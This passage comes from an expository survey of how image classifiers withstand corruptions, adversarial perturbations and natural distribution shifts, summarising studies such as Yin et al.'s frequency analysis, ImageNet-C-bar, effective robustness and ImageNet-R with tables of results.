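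Adding this variant to AugMix raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 88.6% to 89.6%, while adding ordinary adversarial training raised it to 89.0%. Both gains are small, but they exceed the variation of about 0.2 points between repeated runs of the variant alone. On ImageNet-100 the combination gained 1.8 points on corrupted images and lost 1.3 on clean ones. Adversarial training therefore improves corruption robustness slightly beyond what AugMix achieves alone.

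AdvProp, a method from 2020, is designed to avoid the loss of accuracy on clean images. It trains a network on both clean and adversarial images but uses separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, for each kind. After training, the network uses only the batch normalisation layers for clean images. In tests by Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp had 94.7% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 82.9% on corrupted ones, almost the same as the 82.7% from plain L-infinity training with a small budget. Compared with L2 adversarial training, AdvProp was more accurate in fog (88.2% against 77.5%) but less accurate in Gaussian noise (77.0% against 83.4%).

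### Robust fine-tuning of pre-trained networks

Most of these experiments used fairly small networks trained on a single dataset. Researchers now commonly fine-tune a network already trained on a large collection of images. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares methods of adversarial fine-tuning when training data is scarce. It covers 40 pre-trained networks with between 5 and 90 million parameters, including convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, vision transformers, and hybrids of the two. Most were pre-trained with supervision on ImageNet or its larger version, which has about 22,000 categories. Others were pre-trained adversarially, on images without labels, or on pairs of images and captions.

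The researchers fine-tuned each network on six datasets with an L-infinity budget of 4/255, and used two losses. One was the standard adversarial loss. The other, TRADES, treats accuracy and stability separately:

$$L(f(x), y) + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x')\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image $x$. The second measures how much the network's output changes on the perturbed image $x'$, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The tests covered clean images, attacks in three norms and 11 common corruptions.

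TRADES did better overall, especially in large networks. Convolutional networks with supervised pre-training on large datasets often did best, despite the growing popularity of transformers. Adversarial pre-training clearly did best when fine-tuning was short or changed only the last layer, but its advantage shrank in larger networks. These rankings are based on performance across all the tests, so they do not show that one kind of robustness produced the other.

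All 1,440 training configurations in *A Guide to Robust Generalization* used one of the two adversarial losses and the same perturbation budget. The comparison shows which networks benefit most from robust fine-tuning, but not whether ordinary fine-tuning, or a budget nearer 1/255, would have given better accuracy on corrupted images. The 2026 vision-transformer experiment by Stevinson and colleagues, which also measured both kinds of robustness, does not settle the budget question either.

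## Why robustness to one corruption may not carry over to another

Training on noise or adversarial perturbations made networks better at handling noise and some kinds of blur, but worse at fog and low contrast. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) tried to explain this by looking at the coarse and fine patterns that make up a picture.

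### Coarse and fine patterns

A picture can be written as a sum of waves, each a pattern of evenly spaced stripes that fade between light and dark. The Fourier transform calculates the strength of each wave. Waves with low spatial frequency have only a few broad stripes across the picture and carry the general layout of light and dark, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Waves with high spatial frequency have stripes only a pixel or two wide and carry fine detail, such as fur or sharp edges.

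In photographs, the low frequencies, which carry broad patterns, are much stronger than the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. Gaussian noise has the same average strength at every frequency, so it takes much less noise to obscure the fine detail than the broad patterns. Blur also mostly changes the fine detail, whereas fog and reduced contrast mainly change the broad patterns.

Networks can classify images using either low or high frequencies. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy was above 30% when only the lowest frequencies were left and the pictures looked like globs of colour. It was about 50% when only high frequencies were left, which people can hardly see. Ordinary training doesn't penalise a network for using this fine detail, even though noise easily destroys it.

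### Mapping errors one wave at a time

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added a single wave to each test image:

$$\tilde{X}_{i,j} = X + r\,v\,U_{i,j}$$

Here $U_{i,j}$ is a wave with an L2 norm of 1, and $i$ and $j$ set its spacing and direction. The number $v$ sets the size of the perturbation (4 for CIFAR-10), and $r$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Plotting the error rate for every $i$ and $j$ gives a heat map with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

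A CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training made many errors on images perturbed at any but the lowest frequencies. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but slightly increased them at the very lowest. When the perturbation was random noise limited to a narrow band of frequencies, the ordinary network again did far worse than the other two at high frequencies, but had less than half their error rate in the lowest band.

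Yin and colleagues also trained networks whose inputs first passed through a fixed filter that removed either high frequencies (low-pass) or low frequencies (high-pass). This gave the networks a frequency bias without any training on noise.

| CIFAR-10-C images | Ordinary (% correct) | Low-pass filter (% correct) | High-pass filter (% correct) | Gaussian augmentation (% correct) | AutoAugment (% correct) |
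|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 92.3 | 78.3 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 80.5 | 76.2 |
| Pixelation | 73.2 | 91.6 | 62.3 | 89.8 | 70.7 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 71.9 | 94.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 57.0 | 95.3 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.3 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 82.9 | 86.1 |

The low-pass filter alone reproduced most of the pattern, with large gains on blur and pixelation and losses on fog and contrast. It helped much less against noise. The filter kept only 225 of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image and so removed nearly four fifths of the noise energy. Yet accuracy on shot noise rose by only 7 points, compared with 25 for Gaussian augmentation. Training on noise must therefore do more than make a network ignore fine detail.

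A later experiment in *Frequency Regularization* (2025) supports the same conclusion. A network trained with a penalty on large weights relied more on low frequencies and was more robust to blur and low resolution than a network trained without the penalty, but its accuracy fell faster under Gaussian noise.

### Training on noise that resembles fog

If frequency content were all that mattered, training on noise with the same frequencies as fog should protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues measured the average strength of the fog corruption at each frequency and generated random noise to match:

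$$\text{fog noise} = \sum_{i,j} \eta_{i,j}\,U_{i,j}, \qquad \eta_{i,j} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_{i,j}^2)$$

where each $\sigma_{i,j}$ comes from the measurements on real fog corruption. Training on this noise made networks worse at every severity of fog:

| Fog severity | Ordinary training (% correct) | Training on fog noise (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1 | 90.9 |
| 2 | 94.8 | 87.3 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 81.2 |
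| 4 | 90.7 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 74.3 | 46.3 |

The training did make the network more robust to individual low-frequency waves. So a good result on the heat map at fog's frequencies does not guarantee good accuracy in fog, and matching a corruption's frequency profile in training is not enough to make a network robust to it. The experiment does not rule out the narrower claim that a bias towards low frequencies helps with high-frequency corruptions, which has stronger evidence.

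Yin and colleagues suspect that, in photographs, a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but needs the low frequencies to recognise the object. Fog and fog noise also differ in a way the frequency profile doesn't show. Fog reduces the picture's own contrast, so the change it makes depends on the picture, while fog noise is independent of it. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) plots the same kind of spectrum on a logarithmic scale and shows that fog changes high frequencies as well as low ones, though the high-frequency changes were invisible in the original plot.

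### Adversarial perturbations at all frequencies

When Yin and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with PGD, the perturbations were spread evenly over all frequencies. When they attacked an adversarially trained network, the perturbations were mostly low-frequency. Several failed defences had assumed that adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency and could be removed by JPEG compression or a filter. But an ordinary network is fragile at nearly every frequency, so an adversary who cannot use high frequencies can use others.

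Relying on low frequencies does not bring much adversarial robustness either. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained to imitate activity recorded in the human visual system, which makes them harder to attack. They inferred which frequencies each network relied on from the frequencies used in attacks on it. The more robust networks did rely more on the lowest frequencies and on a middle band that people need for recognising objects. Reliance on the middle band had a rank correlation of 0.98 with robustness.

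Shao and colleagues then trained other networks to rely on these bands by scrambling the other frequencies in 30% or 50% of the training images. Favouring the middle band did not improve robustness and sometimes reduced it. Favouring low frequencies helped only a little, even though it changed the networks' frequency reliance far more than imitating brain activity had. The near-perfect correlation was therefore probably a by-product of whatever made the first networks robust.

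### Broader augmentation

Training on more varied image changes is one way to improve robustness to some corruptions without reducing it for others. AutoAugment is a mixture of image transformations that a search algorithm selected for accuracy on clean images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast operations, which overlap with corruptions in the CIFAR-10-C benchmark. It still gave the best average accuracy on the benchmark, and accuracy fell on only one corruption, pixelation.

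When Yin and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on 12 corruptions of ImageNet images, Gaussian augmentation and AutoAugment raised average accuracy by similar amounts, but practically all the benefit of Gaussian augmentation came from the three noise corruptions. Across all 12 corruptions, accuracy averaged 50.9% with ordinary training, 57.4% with Gaussian augmentation and 58.8% with AutoAugment. On the nine corruptions other than noise, the averages were 53.4%, 53.7% and 58.9%, respectively.

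The choice of score can even reverse a conclusion. On CIFAR-10-C, the adversarially trained network had a higher average accuracy than the ordinary one (81% against 77%) but a worse mCE (108, against 100 for the ordinary network, which was the reference). Dividing by the reference network's errors gives extra weight to corruptions that the reference network handles well. On brightness changes, for example, the adversarially trained network had an error rate of 13%, compared with 5% for the ordinary network, which is a difference of only 8 errors per 100 images but a ratio of 2.6.

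Patch Gaussian adds noise only inside a randomly placed square of the image. Gontijo Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*. They designed it to leave some fine detail intact, so that the network learns to use that detail where it is reliable. Using a very large square amounts to ordinary Gaussian augmentation, while using very strong noise in a small square amounts to blanking out part of the image.

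On CIFAR-10, Patch Gaussian raised clean accuracy from 96.2% to 96.6% and reduced the mCE from 100 to 80, or to 86 excluding the noise corruptions. Adding Gaussian noise to whole images lowered clean accuracy to 94.1% and left the mCE excluding noise corruptions almost unchanged, at 99.5. Patch Gaussian helped a ResNet-50 on ImageNet less. It reduced the mCE to 87, but only to 97 excluding the noise corruptions, and clean accuracy fell slightly, from 76.4% to 76.0%.

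### Training on one distortion and testing on another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted ImageNet pictures in 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They compared the networks with people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. A network trained on a single distortion easily beat people on that distortion but did not generally improve on others.

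The most striking failure to generalise was between salt-and-pepper noise and uniform noise, which look much alike. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount within fixed limits. Networks trained on either one scored close to chance (6.25%) on the other. Even networks trained on every distortion except one of these two scored only 11% to 14% on the one left out, while networks trained on that noise itself scored above 70%.

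Yin and colleagues ran a similar test on CIFAR-10-C with much better results. When they trained on every corruption except shot noise, accuracy on shot noise rose from 67.7% to 93.4%, though the training set still included speckle and impulse noise. When they left out fog instead, accuracy on fog was 90.6%, hardly better than the 90.0% from ordinary training, even though the training set still included contrast and brightness changes.

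Robustness can therefore transfer between types of noise, and differences in noise strength may explain part of the disagreement. Geirhos and colleagues reduced the pictures to 30% contrast before adding uniform noise, so the noise was probably much stronger relative to the picture than in CIFAR-10-C. In any case, how similar two corruptions look to a person does not reliably predict whether training on one will help with the other.

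### Measuring similarity with a network

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured similarity through a network's internal responses instead. They took a network with ordinary training and recorded the output $\hat{f}$ of its last hidden layer. They described each transformation $t$, whether an augmentation or a corruption, by the average change it causes in that output:

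$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat{f}(t(x)) - \hat{f}(x)\big]$$

The distance from an augmentation method to a corruption is then

$$d_{\mathrm{MSD}} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \big\|\, f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c}[f(c)] \,\big\|$$

where $\mathbb{A}$ is a large sample of transformations from the augmentation method, and $c$ ranges over random instances of the corruption. Mintun and colleagues call this the minimal sample distance.

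The formula uses the closest augmentation instead of the average one because a network needs only a few relevant examples. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. The error stayed low until almost none of the training images had impulse noise. A method that produces many different transformations can therefore be close to many corruptions at once.

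One study trained a CIFAR-10 network with each of the 512 possible combinations of nine simple operations from AugMix. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between a network's error and the distance from its training augmentations to the corruption was above 0.6, so networks usually made fewer errors on corruptions that resembled those augmentations. Brightness was an exception.

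Some training operations resemble test corruptions in ways that are easy to miss. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture produces an effect like motion blur, and solarising, which inverts the bright pixels, can resemble impulse noise. The benchmark's rules exclude the test corruptions from the training operations, but that does not make a test independent of the training.

### Results on dissimilar corruptions

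To test how far the gains extend, Mintun and colleagues made 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least similar to those in ImageNet-C. The new set, ImageNet-C-bar, includes checkerboard patterns, sparkles and concentric waves. They adjusted the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had about the same error on both sets. They made the final selection before looking at the results for any augmentation method.

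| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-C-bar (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| Adversarial noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 9.3 | 3.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
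| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

(Stylized-ImageNet repaints training images in the style of other pictures, and DeepAugment distorts them inside a neural network.)

Patch Gaussian and AugMix performed almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions Patch Gaussian kept only an eighth of its gain, while AugMix kept more than half. Adversarial noise training did slightly better than AugMix on ImageNet-C but worse on the new corruptions. Five networks whose robustness did not come mainly from augmentation showed no consistent drop in performance. Three of them had lower error on the new set, so the new corruptions were not simply harder.

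Even in a set of ten corruptions, one or two can change the conclusion. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, the error would be 57.3% for AutoAugment and 57.2% for Patch Gaussian, compared with 57.4% for ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data, with separate sets for training, tuning and the final test. They consider the four spare corruptions in ImageNet-C too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

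### The effect of JPEG files

A test can differ from training in ways that nobody intended. Ford and colleagues trained their network on Gaussian noise, yet its accuracy on severe Gaussian noise fell from 57% to 10% when the noisy images were the published JPEG files. In one example, the network recognised a noisy space shuttle with 99% confidence but labelled the same picture a submarine after compression. The network had probably adapted to independent noise, but JPEG compression discards some fine detail in small blocks, so the noise in neighbouring pixels is no longer independent.

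The compression also hides the harm that noise training does. These are the results for Inception v3, averaged over the five severities:

| Corruption | In memory, ordinary (% correct) | In memory, noise-trained (% correct) | JPEG files, ordinary (% correct) | JPEG files, noise-trained (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.3 | 67.5 | 36.6 | 40.3 |
| Shot noise | 38.7 | 67.5 | 34.3 | 38.8 |
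| Fog | 60.0 | 54.0 | 52.4 | 52.3 |
| Contrast | 45.2 | 39.0 | 35.9 | 35.8 |

When the corruptions were applied in memory, noise training gained 27 points on Gaussian noise and lost 6 points each on fog and contrast. On the published compressed files, it gained 4 points and lost almost nothing, so researchers who used only those files would have missed the trade-off. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because its files are uncompressed.

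### Corruptions that take account of depth

ImageNet-C mostly treats a picture as a flat surface, while real fog thickens with distance and a camera blurs only what is out of focus. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, therefore use the depth of each point in the scene. If $R$ is the clean picture, $A$ the colour of the light scattered by the fog and $d$ the distance from the camera, the foggy picture is

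$$I = R\,t + A\,(1 - t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $\beta$ sets the thickness of the fog. The full set has 20 corruptions, including shadows, camera movement and objects that block the view. For ImageNet, which has no depth measurements, a second network estimates the depth.

The general trends on ImageNet matched those on ImageNet-C, but some differences between methods disappeared. Adversarial noise training beat AugMix on the flat corruptions but only equalled it on the new ones. Adding AugMix to DeepAugment also helped much less than it had on ImageNet-C.

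A training experiment measured the transfer more directly, in estimating which way each surface in a scene faces. Training on the flat corruptions reduced the error by 10% on flat corruptions but by only 3% on depth-based ones. Adding depth-based corruptions to the training increased the reductions to 17% on flat corruptions and 12% on depth-based ones.

### Robust pathways inside a network

Some recent work tries to make a network's internal responses more stable without matching the training images to particular corruptions. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each internal feature of a ResNet-18 changes when an image is corrupted, relative to the change in the image. For both noise and fog, the share of stable features fell from the early layers to the later ones.

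They then switched off either the more stable or the less stable half of the pathways in the first stage and retrained a simple classifier on top. Networks that kept the stable pathways lost less accuracy to corruption. Early in training, their method therefore keeps the half of the first-stage filters that respond most stably and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of the ones it kept.

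Yang and colleagues tested the method on all three ImageNet corruption sets. The scores are mCE, so lower is better:

| Network or training | ImageNet-C, before and after | ImageNet-C-bar, before and after | ImageNet-3DCC (depth-based), before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7, 72.4 | 79.4, 78.2 | 73.2, 71.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 72.8, 68.1 | 74.8, 75.4 | 70.3, 68.3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 86.2, 84.9 | 86.4, 86.6 | 82.8, 82.6 |
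| ConvNeXt-base, modern training | 53.6, 50.7 | 53.1, 50.1 | 53.1, 51.8 |

The ResNet-50 improved by 4.3 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.2 on ImageNet-C-bar, and two of the four networks became slightly worse on ImageNet-C-bar. ConvNeXt, the strongest network, improved about equally on both. Selecting stable filters can therefore help with unfamiliar corruptions, but most of these networks gained more on the familiar ImageNet-C.

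## Comparisons of many models on naturally shifted photographs

ImageNet-C and its successors all modify existing photographs. To test whether robustness to these changes carries over to new, unmodified photographs, researchers have evaluated many existing models on several sets of such images. These comparisons need care because a model can score well on new photographs simply by being a better classifier.

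### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, illustrate the problem with two models. Model A's accuracy falls 5 points, from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on shifted data. Model B's accuracy falls 14 points, from 90% to 76%, but it is still more accurate than model A on the shifted data.

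They therefore ask how a model compares with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. If $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted one, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where $\beta(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a model with standard accuracy $x$. Taori and colleagues estimate $\beta$ from models that nobody has tried to make robust. They put both accuracies on a logit scale, $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which stretches the ends of the range, and fit a straight line.

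A second measure compares a model $f'$ with the same model $f$ before an intervention such as adversarial training. This is relative robustness:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

The example doesn't include a baseline, but suppose that ordinary models with standard accuracies of 80% and 90% usually score 68% and 81% on the shifted data. Model A then has an effective robustness of +7 points and model B of −5. If somebody had produced model A by applying a robustness method to model B, the method would have a relative robustness of −1 point, because shifted accuracy fell from 76% to 75%, and it would also have lowered standard accuracy by ten points. Nobody would want to use it, despite model A's high effective robustness. A useful method has to produce a model with positive effective robustness and also have positive relative robustness.

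### When standard accuracy predicts shifted accuracy

Effective robustness only makes sense if ordinary models follow a clear trend. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such trends with more than 3,000 trained models. They used the probit scale, $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, which is very similar to the logit scale. The last column of this table gives the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for:

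| Standard test data | Shifted test data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2, a repeat of the collection | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fog from CIFAR-10-C | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, pre-trained models | 66 | 0.881 |
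| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

(ImageNetV2 is the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected in 2019.)

On CIFAR-10.2, even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding similar training pictures, fell on the same line as neural networks. Training for longer or on more of the CIFAR-10 images moved a model along the line but not off it.

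The trend broke down for some other shifts, notably Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of this in which the data are Gaussian, and a short calculation shows the idea. Let there be two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let the features of class $y$ have mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $w$ then has an accuracy given by

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1) = \frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w}}$$

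If a shift multiplies the means by $a$ and the covariance by $b^2$, the right-hand side changes by the factor $a/b$ whatever the weights are, so all classifiers lie on one line. Adding independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every feature gives instead

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = \frac{w \cdot \mu}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma\, w + \sigma^2 \|w\|_2^2}}$$

and the loss now depends on which features the classifier uses. Take one classifier that uses a feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and another that uses a feature with mean 0.2 and standard deviation 0.1. Both are 97.7% accurate on clean data. With noise of $\sigma = 0.2$, the accuracy of the one with the large feature falls to 97.5% and that of the other to 81.4%. Networks can similarly differ in how much they rely on faint detail without any difference in clean accuracy.

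Natural shifts can also break the trend. One collection of tissue images, used to test tumour detection, comes from hospitals that stain and photograph tissue differently. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from a new hospital. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the trend, so that models with higher standard accuracy do worse on shifted data.

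### The 2020 comparison of 204 models

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a robustness method (such as adversarial training or special augmentation) and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet contains. The synthetic tests included 38 types of corruption, pictures repainted in other styles, and PGD attacks in the L2 and L-infinity norms.

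There were seven natural shifts. Four of them simply consisted of new photographs or single video frames, and standard accuracy predicted performance on these well:

| Test set | Images | $r^2$ of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | A repeat of the ImageNet collection | 1.00 |
| ObjectNet | Household objects at unusual angles and in varied settings | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | Video stills in 30 broad categories | 0.95 |
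| YTBB-Robust, single frames | Video stills in 24 broad categories | 0.83 |

Two further tests used the same videos but counted a model as correct only if it labelled every frame in a short stretch correctly. The last test set was ImageNet-A, which was built from photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it. Above that level, each extra point of standard accuracy came with at least eight points on ImageNet-A, as better networks soon stopped making ResNet-50's mistakes.

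Taori and colleagues then compared models' effective robustness on synthetic tests and on ImageNetV2, leaving out the standard models. For corruptions the correlation was 0.24, so robustness to corruption accounted for only about 6% of the variation in robustness on ImageNetV2. For adversarial attacks it was −0.05, practically zero. They reached similar conclusions for the other natural shifts. As of 2020, then, a good score on ImageNet-C or under attack was a poor guide to whether a model would beat the baseline on new photographs.

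Training on more data helped the most, but unevenly. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures had 1.5. Noisy Student, a very large network that also learned from Google's set of 300 million pictures, had 1.1, meaning its accuracy fell 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6. However, a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million pictures had −0.2.

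To see what about the data mattered, Taori and colleagues trained networks on as little as 1/32 of the ImageNet images, and others on 125, 250 or 500 of its categories. These networks were less accurate but had the same effective robustness on ImageNetV2. More pictures of the same kind therefore did not seem to improve effective robustness, at least below the size of ImageNet. The benefit of the larger collections may have come from their variety or quality, or it may appear only with far more data.

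### What a correlation across existing models can show

The 204 models differed in architecture, size, training data and augmentation all at once, so a correlation between two kinds of robustness could come from another factor that affects both. For example, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under brightness changes or Gaussian blur predicted robustness on new photographs better than most other synthetic measures did. Yet models trained on brightness changes or blur had no substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

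A weak correlation doesn't prove that the two kinds of robustness are unconnected. Few models in the collection were more than a point or two away from the baseline on ImageNetV2, so there was little variation to predict. Sampling error on 10,000 images is around half a point, although some of this is common to all models. An average over 38 corruptions can also hide a useful one, and a method may help with one natural shift but not another. The correlations do show that average scores on synthetic tests didn't help to rank the models of 2020 on ImageNetV2 once their standard accuracy was known. Finding out whether a particular method improves accuracy on new photographs requires comparing the same network with and without it.

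### Neighbouring video frames

Adversarial training had its best result of the seven shifts on the videos. Neighbouring frames look almost the same to a person, but a classifier may label one correctly and the next one wrongly. Taori and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on a single frame ($\mathrm{acc}_1$) and on the worst frame within ten frames on either side ($\mathrm{acc}_2$). The second measure resembles an adversarial test, but it draws the worst case from only about 20 real frames.

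Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and 4.9 on YTBB-Robust. Of the synthetic measures, adversarial robustness also correlated best with these two tests. Training against tiny perturbations seems to make a network's labels more stable under small natural changes too.

But the same models were so much less accurate on single frames that they still did worse than the ordinary network on the hardest ones. For ResNet-50s, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust and −0.7 on YTBB-Robust. Among the networks trained on more data, only Noisy Student combined high accuracy with substantial effective robustness on these tests (2.4 and 7.4 points).

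### Artwork and real blur

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, argued that synthetic tests are more useful than this suggests. They compared versions of the same network on new kinds of images. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet categories, whereas ImageNet was meant to contain only photographs. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 photographs that they found on Flickr by searching for object names together with the word "blurry".

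| Network or training | ImageNet, 200 categories (% correct) | ImageNet-R (% correct) | Synthetic blur (% correct) | Real blur (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1 | 36.1 | 35 | 41.3 |
| Pre-training on ten times the data | 93.0 | 37.2 | 41 | 45.2 |
| Adversarial, L-infinity 4/255 | 74.9 | 31.4 | 26 | 28.4 |
| Speckle noise | 91.9 | 37.9 | 38 | 43.1 |
| AugMix | 92.9 | 41.1 | 46 | 45.6 |
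| DeepAugment | 92.5 | 42.2 | 45 | 45.8 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0 | 46.8 | 55 | 48.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2 | 41.3 | 42 | 45.7 |

DeepAugment and AugMix both train networks on artificially distorted images. Together they raised accuracy on the unaltered images of ImageNet-R by 10.7 points and left standard accuracy almost unchanged, so greater overall accuracy cannot explain the gain. Taori and colleagues confirmed the result with their own measure, effective robustness, which was 11.2 points for the combination on ImageNet-R.

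The networks also ranked in much the same order on real blur as on the four synthetic blurs of ImageNet-C, but the gains were smaller. The combination gained 20 points on synthetic blur and 7 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, the sampling error on each accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the small differences between AugMix, DeepAugment and ResNet-152 may be due to chance. Real blurry photographs may also differ from ImageNet in other ways, such as composition, that training on distorted images does not address.

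Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 4.7 points on ImageNet-R and by 12.9 on real blur. But Taori and colleagues found one adversarially trained network, with layers that remove noise from its internal signals, that was more accurate on ImageNet-R than its ordinary counterpart. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points and its relative robustness 5.7. AdvProp, which trains on both clean and adversarial images, reached 57.8% on ImageNet-R, the best result in the comparison for any model without extra training data.

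So adversarial training can help with a natural shift, even by the stricter of the two measures. This may be because it discourages a network from relying on fine texture, which differs greatly between a photograph of a dog and a cartoon of one. But another adversarially trained network lost accuracy on the same images, so the benefit must depend on details such as the architecture, the budget or the denoising layers.

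### Other cameras, years and countries

The results were less encouraging when the shift did not affect texture. Hendrycks and colleagues trained networks to recognise types of business from pictures of shopfronts in Google Street View. All 200,000 training images came from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, and from one camera system. Each new test set changed only one of these conditions:

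| Training | Same conditions (% correct) | Older camera (% correct) | Year 2017 (% correct) | France (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.8 | 71.4 | 72.3 | 43.3 |
| Speckle noise | 71.5 | 70.5 | 70.8 | 42.6 |
| DeepAugment | 69.5 | 68.8 | 69.8 | 40.9 |
| AugMix | 73.4 | 72.0 | 73.5 | 44.6 |

The ordinary network did only 1.4 points worse when the camera changed, but nearly 30 points worse when the country changed. French shopfronts look different from North American ones, and none of the augmentation methods reduced the drop in France much. AugMix gained 1.3 points there, but it had also gained about half of that under the original conditions. Results were similar on photographs of clothing that varied in size, viewpoint, zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. Most of the improvement on shifted images tracked the improvement on ordinary ones.

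Even the benefit of extra data depended on the shift. Pre-training on ten times as many pictures raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 2.2% to 11.4% but added only about one percentage point on ImageNet-R. DeepAugment and AugMix showed the opposite pattern, helping more on ImageNet-R and adding under two points on ImageNet-A. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored 75.8% on ImageNet-R, against 42.5% for the same design without them, but Instagram contains a lot of artwork, so ImageNet-R may not have been a shift for that network.

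Hendrycks and colleagues presented their findings as evidence against the view that robustness methods cannot help with natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had claimed only that such methods offered "little to no improvement" on the shifts then available, and they reported the ImageNet-R exceptions themselves. Much of the disagreement stems from the choice of test. ImageNetV2 differs so little from ImageNet that a robustness method may have little to fix. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate by Logan Engstrom and colleagues that accuracy would fall by only 3.6 points on ImageNetV2, instead of 11 to 14, after correcting for statistical biases in how its images were selected.

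### Choosing corruptions that predict natural shifts

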